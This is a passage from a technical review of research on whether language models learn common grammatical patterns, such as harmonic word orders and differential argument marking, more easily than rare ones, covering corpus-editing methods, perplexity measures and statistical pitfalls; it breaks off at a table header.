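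Categorial grammar can also describe constructions that no context-free grammar handles in general. Swiss German, for example, has sentences with the order "we Hans the house helped paint". Hans is helped and the house is painted, so lines drawn from each noun to its verb would cross. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, added such sentences to a set of 32 languages. They kept only two basic orders, subject-object-verb and verb-object-subject, because linguists have found the construction only in languages with those orders, and they would have had to guess its form in any other.

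### Editing a real corpus

Top-down construction starts with sentences that somebody actually wrote. In each of their altered versions of English and Japanese, Xu and colleagues reversed one of five kinds of head-dependent pair, whose orders tend to match across the world's languages:

- verb and object ("read" + "the book")
- adposition and noun phrase ("in" + "the garden")
- copula and predicate ("was" + "happy")
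- auxiliary and verb phrase ("has" + "read the book")
- noun and genitive ("the roof" + "of the house")

A program called a parser first draws a tree for each sentence, in which every word except one hangs from another word. Each link has a label for the relationship, such as "subject" or "object". The links connect single words, but the algorithm must move whole phrases, so it groups each of the two linked words with the words that hang from it, directly or indirectly, into a span. Moving the object "book", for example, also moves "the". The exact boundaries of a span depend on the language and construction, and moving a verb leaves its subject behind.

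The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and works down each branch, swapping every pair of the chosen kind. Take the reversal of verb and object in this sentence:

> she says that he put the book on the table

1. The top word is "says", and its object is the whole clause "that he put the book on the table". Swapping the two gives "she that he put the book on the table says".
2. Inside the clause, "put" has two dependents that count as objects, "the book" and "on the table". The algorithm reflects them around the verb, so the one that was nearer stays nearer: "on the table the book put".
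3. No pairs of this kind remain, and the finished sentence is "she that he on the table the book put says".

The reflection in the second step turns H D₁ D₂ into D₂ D₁ H, where H is a head and D₁ and D₂ are its dependents. Without the reflection, the edit would change each dependent's distance from its verb as well as its side, and the change in distance alone might make a model learn the altered language more slowly.

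"On the table" keeps its preposition in front because this version changes only the order of verbs and objects. In the adposition version, the same sentence would be "she says that he put the book the table on".

### Decisions that the parser cannot make

The parser's labels do not match the linguists' categories exactly, so Xu and colleagues had to add their own rules. Linguists have no agreed test for what counts as an object. The researchers considered five definitions, from strict to very loose, and chose a loose one that includes indirect objects, complement clauses and prepositional phrases like "on the table". The parser also gives "John's book" and "the roof of the house" the same label, though the possessor comes first in one and last in the other, and the algorithm swaps only the kind with "of".

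Some sentences are ambiguous even with the right tree. In "we sing and dance in the park", both verbs share the final phrase, so the reversed version should be "we in the park sing and dance". "We dance and play tag" gets the same tree, although "tag" is the object of "play" alone, so the algorithm wrongly produces "we tag dance and play".

The algorithm needed further rules for Japanese. A Japanese speaker can mark a phrase as the topic of the sentence, which often hides whether it is the subject or the object, so the algorithm leaves topics where they are. Moving an auxiliary also works slightly differently in the two languages. In English, the algorithm moves it past the whole verb phrase, turning "she has read the book" into "she read the book has". Japanese auxiliaries are more like verb endings, so Xu and colleagues moved them only past the verb.

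### How accurate are the edits?

Earlier studies that edited corpora usually did not measure how well the editing worked. Xu and colleagues checked a sample of sentences from each language's training text (120 for verb and object, and 40 for each of the other pairs). An annotator listed the swaps that should have been made in each sentence and compared them with the swaps the algorithm made. Precision is the percentage of the algorithm's swaps that were correct, and recall is the percentage of the required swaps that it made correctly. The annotator also rated each edited sentence from 1 (serious errors throughout) to 5 (perfect).

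| Pair | English: precision / recall | English: rating | Japanese: precision / recall | Japanese: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary and verb | 95.8 / 95.8 | 5.0 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 4.5 |
| Noun and genitive | 80.0 / 80.0 | 4.8 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 4.8 |
| Adposition and noun phrase | 78.9 / 81.8 | 4.7 | 85.8 / 89.0 | 4.6 |
| Verb and object | 74.4 / 73.4 | 4.3 | 85.9 / 81.6 | 4.2 |
| Copula and predicate | 59.1 / 54.2 | 4.4 | 55.0 / 55.0 | 4.8 |

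The two measures treat near misses differently, which helps explain why the copula scores are low while the ratings are above 4. For example, the algorithm changed "he was active in the rsp student wing" to "he active was in the rsp student wing", but the annotator wanted "was" at the end. Because the algorithm had moved the wrong span, the swap counted as an error in both precision and recall, though a reader would consider the mistake small.

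The ratings may also be somewhat too high. The sample for each pair included 20 sentences that the algorithm had not changed, and an unchanged sentence is usually correct. The researchers did the annotation themselves, and only one person assessed each sentence. Errors also accumulate within a sentence. Precision for English adpositions was 78.9%, so if errors are independent, a sentence with three swaps would have all three correct only about half the time (0.789³ ≈ 0.49).

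### What to compare the altered language with

Before parsing, Xu and colleagues removed all punctuation and converted the text to lower case. These changes alone might make a language harder to learn, because commas and capitals carry information about structure. They therefore compared models trained on the altered languages with models trained on a baseline corpus, which was prepared in the same way but had no swaps. They also trained models on the untouched text. These predicted their text only slightly better than the baseline models predicted theirs, so the preparation had done little harm.

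A second control is for the influence of the rest of the language. In 2019 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues rearranged the subjects, verbs and objects of English sentences and found that networks did best with the English order, subject-verb-object. White and Cotterell objected that the phrases within the sentences still had English order. The networks might have done best with subject-verb-object because it matched the rest of the language, even if they had no bias toward that order itself.

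Xu and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of matching, so they had the opposite worry, that a model might simply prefer heads on one side. If they had worked only with English, a model that preferred prepositions in any language would have looked like one that preferred harmony. They therefore made the mirror-image changes to Japanese, where heads normally come last. For adpositions, the design looks like this:

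| | Prepositions | Postpositions |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb before object** | Real English | Edited English |
| **Verb after object** | Edited Japanese | Real Japanese |

A model with a general preference for prepositions should learn edited Japanese, which has prepositions, more easily than real Japanese, which has postpositions. If the model has more trouble with both edited languages than with the real ones, a preference for prepositions or postpositions cannot be the reason.

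Edits that add symbols to the text need another control. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) used English as the control for impossible languages. Suppose one such language reverses part of each sentence and has a special marker where the reversal begins. If the marker can appear anywhere, it is hard to predict, and plain English would have an unfair advantage. Putting markers in the same places in the English text removes this advantage, because the two versions then differ only in the reversal.

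### Control or realism

White and Cotterell describe the choice of method as a trade-off between control and realism, and chose as much control as possible. They consider edited English a midpoint that maximises neither.

The drawback of this control is that the invented sentences mean nothing. One of El-Naggar and colleagues' English-like sentences is "fluffy soft and intelligent mango ga controls owl o", where "ga" and "o" mark the subject and object. The program picks each word without regard to the others, so a mango is as likely as a person to be the subject of "controls". In real text, words give clues about other words. For example, "coffee" is much more likely than "owl" after "she drank the". Word order determines which of these clues a reader or model gets first, but invented sentences contain no such clues. El-Naggar and colleagues' languages also have no tenses or agreement, and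 every word belongs to exactly one category, so a model never has to work out whether a word like "walk" is a noun or a verb.

Arzt and colleagues found that Transformers preferred dependents before heads in their invented languages, whereas models with the same design, trained on enough real text, did best on languages like English. Verbs were harder to predict than subjects or objects in the invented languages, but were the easiest of the three in real ones. Arzt and colleagues suggest that the preference in the invented languages may arise partly because those languages had grammar but no meaning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, though, because real corpora also differ in quality, writing system and much else.

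Edited corpora retain the meanings, rare constructions and uneven frequencies of real text. But researchers can edit only what a parser can analyse. Xu and colleagues chose Wikipedia over speech addressed to children, which would have been closer to a child's experience, because their parsers had been trained on writing similar to Wikipedia's and would make fewer mistakes on it.

### Could the mistakes explain the findings?

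In Xu and colleagues' design, both harmonic languages are real and both non-harmonic ones are edited, so any damage from editing affects only the non-harmonic languages. The baseline corpus does not control for this damage because it contains no swaps. The mirrored design does not control for it either, because the Japanese edits also contain errors. White and Cotterell's 64 languages avoid the problem because all are equally artificial and none contains mistakes.

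Xu and colleagues accept that this noise might explain their findings, but reply that most of the altered languages were about as predictable as the originals. They add that the verb-object languages had the lowest ratings and the worst perplexity, but that the other languages did not follow this pattern.

The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks. It is based on a test in the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper, which compared final perplexities and found a significant difference for only one of the ten altered languages. Each comparison had only six pairs of models, so this kind of two-sided test could reach significance only if all six differences were in the same direction. It would therefore miss many real differences. The published version reports that GPT-2, one of the two model designs, consistently finished with somewhat worse perplexity on the altered languages.

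Equal final scores would also be stronger evidence against random errors than against systematic ones. Random errors make text permanently less predictable, but a parser tends to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. A model can eventually learn that "was" goes in the wrong place before certain phrases, just as it learns an irregular verb. Such errors would slow learning without much harming the final result, and slower learning is Xu and colleagues' main finding.

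The English auxiliary language is better evidence for their conclusion. Its edits were almost perfect, with 95.8% precision and an average rating of 5.0, yet over the whole course of training the models predicted it significantly less well than real English. Parser errors are unlikely to explain this difference, although the estimate of their frequency comes from only 40 sentences.

Researchers could avoid parser errors by using text with hand-corrected trees, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, but there is far less of it. They could also reverse all five pairs at once. The edited English would then put its heads last much more consistently, and it would contain the errors of all five edits. If models still learned it more easily than English with only its adpositions reversed, parser errors could not be the reason.

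## How do researchers measure which language a model learns more easily?

Researchers have no agreed measure of how easily a model learns a language, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Most studies train a separate model on each language and test how well it predicts new sentences of that language. Others test a single rule by checking which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. Researchers can run either test only at the end of training or at many checkpoints during it. Two languages that look equally easy on one measure may look quite different on another.

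### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token, in bits, is

S(*w*ₜ) = −log₂ P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a token of which it was certain has a surprisal of 0. Perplexity is based on the average over *N* tokens of text held back from training:

PPL = 2^A, where A = (1/*N*) Σ S(*w*ₜ)

A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Halving the perplexity always lowers the average surprisal by one bit per token, whether perplexity falls from 200 to 100 or from 40 to 20.

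Studies differ in how they average perplexity. In *Mission*, Kallini and colleagues calculated a perplexity for each of 10,000 test sentences and took the geometric mean, so a sentence of four tokens had as much influence as one of forty. Averaging over all the tokens would give the longer sentence ten times the weight.

### Summarising a learning curve

In a hypothetical example, researchers train one model on a real language and another on an altered version of it, and test both after every 100 training steps.

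| Training steps | Perplexity, real language | Perplexity, altered language | Gap | Gap in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 260 | 60 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 80 | 110 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by final perplexity, the languages are equally easy. The mean gap between the curves gives a different answer. If *R*ₖ and *A*ₖ are the perplexities on the real and altered languages at checkpoint *k*, and there are *K* checkpoints, then

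mean gap = (1/*K*) Σ (*A*ₖ − *R*ₖ) = (60 + 30 + 8 + 0) / 4 = 24.5

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) uses this measure but subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative value there means the real language was easier.

The area under the curve adds up the strips between neighbouring checkpoints, where *t*ₖ is the number of steps at checkpoint *k*:

AUC = Σ ½(PPLₖ + PPLₖ₊₁)(*t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*ₖ)

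This gives 23,500 for the real language and 30,300 for the altered one. When checkpoints are evenly spaced, comparing areas is almost the same as taking the mean gap, except that the first and last checkpoints have half the weight. Arzt and colleagues tested their models every 50 steps and found that models that learned a language faster also tended to finish with a lower perplexity on it. Their ranking of languages therefore changed little whether they used the whole curve or only the final perplexity.

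A third way to compare curves is to count the steps to a threshold:

T(*c*) = the smallest *t* at which PPL ≤ *c*

In the example, the model trained on the real language reaches a perplexity of 100 by step 200 and the other model by step 300. But if the threshold is 50, both models first reach it at the step 300 checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would separate them, but the size of the difference would still depend on the threshold, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the curves.

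The mean gap has a similar weakness. The first checkpoint accounts for 60 of the 98 points in the total, but only about a third of the total when the gap is measured in bits. At that stage a model is still learning which words are common, which has little to do with word order. Averages can also hide learning curves that cross. In some of Arzt and colleagues' languages with subject-verb-object order, putting heads first made a language easier at the very start of training, by up to 28 points of perplexity, but harder by step 100.

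*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) plots average surprisal instead of perplexity and measures only the area between the curve and its final value. If researchers score each piece of text just before the model trains on it, this area roughly estimates how many bits of structure the model has absorbed from the text. The area is small for very simple text, which a model learns at once, and also for random text, which has no structure to learn. A small area therefore does not by itself show that a language is easy.

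### What a perplexity gap means

A model's perplexity may be high because it has learned badly or because the language is hard for anyone to predict. To separate these, let *p*(*y*) be the true probability of a sentence *y* in the language and *q*(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average surprisal per sentence, known as the cross-entropy, has two parts:

−Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *q*(*y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*) + Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

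cross-entropy = H + D

H is the entropy of the language, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal caused by the model's errors. With an average of *n* tokens per sentence, perplexity is 2^(H/*n*) × 2^(D/*n*). Because D is never negative, no learner can achieve a perplexity below 2^(H/*n*).

Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, but a comparison does not require it if both languages have the same entropy. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, built their experiment on this fact. If researchers reverse every sentence in a corpus, a sentence that had a probability of one in a million turns into a different string with a probability of one in a million. The probabilities themselves do not change, so H stays the same. The same is true of any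 one-to-one rewriting, in which each sentence has exactly one altered form and no two sentences share one. If the rewriting also keeps the number of tokens, then

log₂(PPL altered / PPL real) = (D altered − D real) / *n*

Apart from sampling error, any gap must come from the learner, which includes the network, its training procedure and the amount of training text. Such gaps are common because entropy reflects how well a predictor with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power would do. A real model may, for example, rely heavily on the last few words, and a rewriting can make those words less informative without changing the entropy.

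The token count matters because perplexity is calculated from the average surprisal per token. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a total surprisal of 60 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2⁶ = 64. Adding a marker that the model can predict with certainty leaves the total at 60 bits but spreads it over eleven tokens, so perplexity falls to about 44 even though the model predicts the original words no better.

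### When the alteration changes the entropy

Some edits give two different sentences the same altered form, which lowers the language's entropy. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) rearranged the noun phrases of four languages into fixed orders. English usually puts a numeral before an adjective but also allows "a beautiful five days", and a fixed order removes this variation. Every fixed-order version had lower perplexity than the original, even when the fixed order was the language's own usual one, though in most of the languages the differences were not significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lower entropy may be responsible. If so, the result is not evidence that models prefer unusual orders.

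No fixed rule can raise the entropy of whole sentences, so the parser errors in Xu and colleagues' corpora cannot raise it if the parser always analyzes the same sentence the same way.

Random shuffling does raise the entropy. Ten different words have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a fresh random choice among them adds log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits. Shuffling also removes whatever uncertainty there was about the original order, so the net increase is

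log₂(10!) − H(order | words)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the real order once the ten words are known. If the words could form four equally likely sentences, this term is 2 bits and the increase is 19.8 bits. If only one order is possible, the increase is 21.8 bits, or 2.18 bits per word, and the lowest achievable perplexity is 2^2.18 ≈ 4.5 times as high. A perfect learner with a perplexity of 20 on the real sentences would then have a perplexity of about 90 on the shuffled ones.

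Someya and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting models' high perplexity on the randomly shuffled English in *Mission* as a failure to learn. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), for example, large models reached perplexities below 5 on most of the altered languages but remained near 9 on random shuffles. The paper attributes this to the loss of information about meaning, but the entropy added by random shuffling would keep perplexity high even for a model that had learned everything there was to learn. Shuffles that always rearrange sentences of the same length in the same way are one-to-one, so comparing them with English is fair.

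### Comparing different languages

Perplexities are much harder to compare between languages such as English and Finnish than between versions of one language, because they depend on how a program called a tokeniser divides the text. A sentence with a total of 60 bits of surprisal has a perplexity of 64 if the tokeniser divides it into ten whole words, but 16 if it is divided into fifteen pieces.

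Sentence length causes a related problem. A model has little context at the start of a sentence, so a corpus of short sentences tends to have a higher average surprisal when researchers score each sentence separately. Languages also need different numbers of words to express the same thing, and a language that conveys more in each word usually has a higher surprisal per word.

One remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues did this for Japanese, which has no spaces between words, because changing the word order also changed how many tokens the tokeniser produced. This works well for versions of one language, since they have the same characters. It works less well between writing systems, because a Chinese sentence has far fewer characters than its English translation. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*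 (2018), by Ryan Cotterell and colleagues, therefore introduced bits per English character, which requires translations of the same sentences:

BPEC = total surprisal of the text in the language tested / number of characters in its English version

The denominator is the same for every language, so the measure compares the total number of bits each model needs for the same content. Arzt and colleagues used this measure for real languages. They could compare perplexities directly for their 192 invented languages because these share a vocabulary and a tokeniser. They also retrained all 192 models with another type of tokeniser and obtained nearly the same ranking.

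Comparing models on translated text is still imperfect. Cotterell and colleagues point out that each sentence was originally written in one language and translated into the others, and that the translations may be more or less natural. Languages also require speakers to express different things. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Finnish translation can leave out information that the English sentence must include. A later study by Sabrina Mielke and colleagues, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), found that grammatical features did not significantly predict which languages were harder for models, but vocabulary size and sentence length in characters correlated well with difficulty.

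These problems affect two studies that looked for a boundary between all real languages and all impossible ones. Yang and colleagues compared perplexity per token, although they tested all 12 languages on the same translated sentences. Chinese had the lowest perplexity and Arabic the highest, but the Chinese tokeniser worked on single characters and the others on larger pieces. Among the other 11 languages, those with more tokens per word tended to have higher perplexity (correlation 0.56). The correlation was not statistically significant, but 11 languages are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

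Ziv and colleagues split the text of nine languages at spaces and used the same vocabulary size for each. They acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged languages with many word forms. One of their tests compares the variation in perplexity between languages with the variation between versions of the same language. Tokenisation can increase the variation between languages without affecting the variation within each one, so this test is weaker than their comparisons within each language.

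### Testing a single rule

Perplexity covers every token in the test text, including many that have nothing to do with the altered rule. Minimal pairs are more specific. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, and its accuracy over *n* pairs is

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[P(correctᵢ) > P(incorrectᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5. "Correct" means correct in the language the model was trained on, so a model of English with postpositions should prefer "the garden in" to "in the garden". Both sentences contain the same words, which prevents a model from succeeding just because one has more common words.

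Xu and colleagues also tested whether changing one rule made other rules harder to learn. They took five pairs from each of the 67 sets in BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs covering English grammar, and applied their word-order edits to both sentences in each pair. They did the same with a Japanese collection.

Kallini and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence, which accuracy does not show. They tested languages in which a marker comes after each verb, and subtracted the marker's surprisal from the surprisal of the word that would follow if the marker were missing. A large positive difference means the model strongly expects the marker in that position.

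Yang and colleagues instead compared the accuracy of two models, one trained on the real language and one on the altered language. They tested both on the same pairs, scored each by the rules of its own language, and subtracted the altered-language model's accuracy from the real-language model's. A score of 1 would mean that both models always preferred the real order. The researchers interpret a score of 0 as meaning that each model always followed its training, but two models that were each right 60% of the time would also score 0. Readers therefore need both accuracies as well as the difference.

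Perplexity and minimal pairs can lead to different conclusions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, perplexity did not distinguish noun-phrase orders that exist from those that do not, but minimal pairs did. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, an older type of network, but generalised grammatical rules less well. A model can lower its perplexity by learning which words are common or occur together, without learning any more grammar.

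Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, argue that neither perplexity nor learning speed directly measures an ability whose absence could explain why nobody speaks a language. They tested models on minimal pairs and had them produce sentences. Altering the language reduced accuracy on the pairs only gradually, but greatly reduced the number of good long sentences the models produced. Testing production as well is useful because people have to produce a language to pass it on, but researchers then need a reliable way to judge sentences in a language with no speakers.

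### How many independent results are there?

For each altered language, Xu and colleagues compared their six pairs of runs using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of the paired differences. If the altered language were no harder, all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of directions would be equally likely. All six differences go the same way in two of these combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/64 ≈ 0.03. If only the smallest difference goes the other way, the *p*-value is 4/64 ≈ 0.06.

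The problem gets worse when researchers run more than one test. Xu and colleagues ran 30 tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a *p*-value below 0.0017. Reaching that would take at least 11 pairs of runs.

To compare whole learning curves, Xu and colleagues used the scores from all 12 epochs, or passes through the text. This gave 72 pairs of scores for each altered language, and real English was now significantly easier than all five of its altered versions. But the 72 pairs come from the same six pairs of runs. Each epoch continues training from the previous epoch's weights, so a model that is behind at one checkpoint will probably be behind at the next. A run that goes badly because of its random starting weights may therefore be counted as 12 pieces of evidence instead of one. For BLiMP, they also counted 12 categories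 of grammar separately, which turned the six pairs of runs into 864 pairs of scores.

The resulting *p*-values are much too small. On the minimal pairs for word order, eight of the ten comparisons gave values below 10⁻¹², but six independent pairs cannot give a value below 0.03. The result for English auxiliaries, whose edits contained very few errors, depends on the test with 72 scores and is less certain than its significance suggests. A better test would reduce each run to one number, such as the area under its curve, and compare the six pairs. The differences may still be real, since models trained on the altered languages lagged behind on the word-order pairs for every rule, in both English and Japanese and with both network designs. This consistency is better evidence than the *p*-values.

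Yang and colleagues tested each of 12 checkpoints separately, using three seeds per language, so they avoided counting checkpoints as extra runs. They then corrected for making 12 tests. This correction is valid even though the checkpoints are related, but three runs per language give a very rough estimate of how much runs vary.

Some studies have no repeated runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per language and calculated confidence intervals from the variation within each run, but cautions that these do not replace measuring variation between runs. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have done a single run for each language and version, judging by their reported computing time. They found the real language easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, which a binomial test did not distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.89). This test treats the comparisons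 as independent, although several share a baseline model, and counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. It also combines very different alterations. The real language was easier in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence.

### Can random seeds play the part of participants?

Psychologists test many people because they want to draw conclusions about people in general, who differ in memory, attention and the languages they know. Models that differ only in their random seed don't vary in these ways, so training more of them only makes the result more precise for that network design, training method and corpus.

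With enough seeds, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose an altered language raises final perplexity by 0.1 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs of runs. The same average difference of 0.1 is about one standard error from zero with five pairs and five standard errors from zero with 100 pairs.

Arzt and colleagues generated ten separate sets of sentences for each language and trained a model on each set, which is closer to testing a sample of participants. Their results therefore do not depend on one particular set of sentences, though all the models had the same design and training settings. Those settings can affect results more than the random seed does. In their pilot experiments, the default value of weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, roughly doubled perplexity.

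Disagreements between studies may have a similar cause. Ziv and colleagues used a different tokeniser, training set and learning-rate schedule from *Mission*, and found no consistent preference for real languages. They admit that these choices could have changed the result, but argue that a theory linking learning curves to human languages should not depend on such details. This is a fair objection to claims about Transformers in general, but it applies equally to their own result, which comes from one design and one set of training choices.

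Researchers who want to generalise beyond one training recipe need to vary the recipe and train with a few seeds for each version. They can then use a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates several sources of variation at once. Mielke and colleagues recommend this approach for separating the effects of language, sentence, network design and training procedure. It requires a reasonable number of examples of each factor, and two network designs are too few to estimate how much designs differ.

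## Do models learn common grammatical patterns more easily than rare ones?

Small Transformers usually learned the word order of real English and Japanese a little faster than rarer orders that researchers created by editing the text. In invented languages, Transformers often learned rare patterns at least as easily as common ones. Results also varied with the network, the amount of training text and the test, so these experiments do not support a general claim that models share human preferences.

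### Real word orders and edited ones

Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of network on English, Japanese and their ten altered versions. GPT-2 small predicts the next word, and LTG-BERT is a masked model that formed the basis of a winning BabyLM Challenge entry. They trained each model for 12 passes through 100 million words, with three random seeds per language. They then compared each altered language with the baseline corpus.

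| Measure | Altered languages that were significantly harder | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 of 10 | English with verb and object reversed |
| Perplexity over all 12 passes | 5 of 10 | All five English versions, no Japanese ones |
| Minimal pairs for the reversed pattern, over all 12 passes | 10 of 10 | All |
| Minimal pairs for grammar in general, over all 12 passes | 6 of 10 | Some from each language |

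The last three rows overstate the statistical certainty because their tests count each run many times. The best evidence of a preference is how consistently the real language scored higher on the minimal pairs for the reversed pattern.

All of the models learned the altered orders, choosing the correct order far more often than chance. Some GPT-2 models eventually did almost as well on an altered language as on the real one. The main difference was that the models learned the altered orders more slowly. Reversing one pattern also slightly slowed the learning of other grammatical rules, but after correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant for only four of the ten languages.

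It is odd that perplexity favoured real English but not real Japanese. One possible reason is that the models prefer heads first as well as preferring harmony. Reversing a pattern in English breaks harmony and puts a head last, whereas reversing one in Japanese breaks harmony but puts a head first. If *h* is the benefit of harmony and *d* is the benefit of putting heads first, the disadvantage of the altered language is:

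English: *h* + *d*

Japanese: *h* − *d*

The two benefits add up in English but at least partly cancel out in Japanese. A preference for putting heads first could therefore explain much of the perplexity result. It could not explain the minimal-pair results, where real Japanese also did better.

Experiments with reversed sentences suggest that models favor common patterns only slightly, if at all. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They varied the word order from the original, through complete irregularity, to full reversal. Irregular order made every language harder to predict, but reversal made little difference. The typical gap between an order and its mirror image was about 6% of the effect of complete irregularity.

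Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that their models were not very sensitive to the typological correlations that reversal breaks. This is not evidence against a preference for harmony, because a reversed harmonic language is still harmonic. "She slept in the garden" becomes "garden the in slept she", which has a postposition and puts the adpositional phrase before the verb, as Japanese does. A model that learned harmonic languages more easily, regardless of their direction, would learn both versions about equally well.

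### Invented languages

In 2021, White and Cotterell trained models on 64 invented languages and found little relation between how well the models learned a word order and how common that order is in human languages. LSTMs had almost the same perplexity on all 64 languages. Transformers varied much more, but they did about as well with object-verb-subject order, which is extremely rare, as with subject-object-verb, the most common order in the world.

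They also tested for harmony by estimating how perplexity changed when two kinds of phrase had their heads on the same side. If harmony made languages easier for the Transformers to learn, matching should have lowered perplexity for most pairs. Perplexity fell when the order of subject and verb phrase matched the order of verb and object, but it rose when the order of verb and object matched that of noun and relative clause. Matching adpositions with other kinds of phrase did not lower perplexity much, although in human languages adpositions nearly always match the verb.

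Perhaps these networks lacked some human limitation. In *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this idea with 23 kinds of model, five seeds each, on a slightly changed set of 64 languages. They stated their linking hypothesis openly. Common word orders should cost a learner less, and a model's perplexity after training measures that cost:

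frequency of an order ∝ −(perplexity on that order)

To test this, researchers estimated how common each of 64 word-order combinations is from a database of 1,616 languages, then correlated these estimates with the models' perplexities. Some models learned only to predict words, while others also learned to predict sentence structure, either top-down or left-corner. A top-down model predicts a phrase before seeing any of its words, whereas a left-corner model waits until it has the first part of the phrase. Left-corner parsing needs more memory when one clause sits in the middle of another, a structure that people also struggle with and that is typical of non-harmonic languages.

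Left-corner models generally matched the world's languages better than models that predicted only words. Restricting memory also helped in some families of models. But the structural models received the correct tree for every training sentence, which no child does, so part of their advantage may come from this information.

No model reproduced the ranking of subject, verb and object orders by how common they are. Object-verb-subject was too easy for the models, and subject-verb-object was too hard. The correlations were higher when the researchers compared only languages with the same basic order. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to mention the doer of an action first, for reasons unrelated to how predictable the words are.

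El-Naggar and colleagues found a clearer match between model performance and how common a word order is when they tested models on longer sentences than those in training. Across their 96 languages, simple recurrent networks did slightly better on rare orders than on common ones when the test sentences were as short as the training sentences, but did better on common orders when the sentences had 11 to 20 words. Common orders may therefore make it easier to extend a rule, even if they do not make familiar kinds of sentence easier to predict.

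### A ranking that changed with the amount of text

Arzt and colleagues used GPT-2-style Transformers and found almost the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. In their 192 invented languages, perplexity generally rose with the number of phrase types that put the head first, whatever the basic order of subject, verb and object. The position of relative clauses had the largest effect. With 5 MB of training text, putting the clause before its noun lowered perplexity by four to seven points, although in human languages the clause follows the noun about four times as often as it precedes it.

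Left-branching languages put dependents first. People in artificial language learning experiments favour harmony, which is consistency in either direction, so a preference for left-branching languages is not a preference for harmony. For each of the six basic word orders, the combination that the models learned most easily had no close equivalent among real languages, with the partial exception of one that resembled Mandarin.

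The ranking of basic word orders changed with the amount of text. With 5 MB, subject-object-verb was the easiest and verb-subject-object the hardest. With 10 MB, the three orders that put the verb before the subject were the easiest, and subject-verb-object was the hardest. The network had the same design in both cases, so the design alone cannot determine the ranking.

For real text, they evaluated existing monolingual models of 68 languages. The table shows the median bits per English character, where lower is better.

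| Basic order | 5 MB of text | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object (32 languages) | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| Subject-object-verb (22 languages) | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |

The difference was absent at first and grew to about 10%. It still grew with the amount of text when the researchers controlled for the complexity of word forms, the resources available for each language and the share of text from the web. It also appeared when they compared only languages with alphabets.

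Arzt and colleagues attribute this advantage to the quality of the training text rather than to word order, since English and many other well-resourced languages have subject-verb-object order. Their results for BLOOM, one of the multilingual models they tested, support this explanation. BLOOM showed no advantage for subject-verb-object order, and most of its languages with that order are African languages with very little training text. However, nobody measured text quality directly, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

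### Marking subjects and objects

Grammars can also show who did what to whom by adding a marker to the subject or object. In Hebrew, a definite object takes the marker "et", so the Hebrew for "Dani met the student" includes "et" and the Hebrew for "Dani met a student" does not. Linguists call marking only some subjects or objects differential argument marking.

Languages with such systems tend to mark the less common type of subject or object. For example, objects are more often indefinite than definite, and Hebrew marks the definite ones. These languages also apply such rules to objects far more often than to subjects.

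Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, tested both tendencies by inserting markers into English film and television subtitles. Their 18 rules combined three choices:

- whether the rule depended on a noun phrase being animate, definite or a pronoun
- whether it looked at the object, the subject or a comparison of the two
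- whether it marked the unusual case or the usual one

They trained one GPT-2 small model on each version and tested it on 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they had the marker. The models reproduced the tendency to mark the unusual case but showed hardly any preference for marking objects.

| Rules that look at only one noun phrase | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
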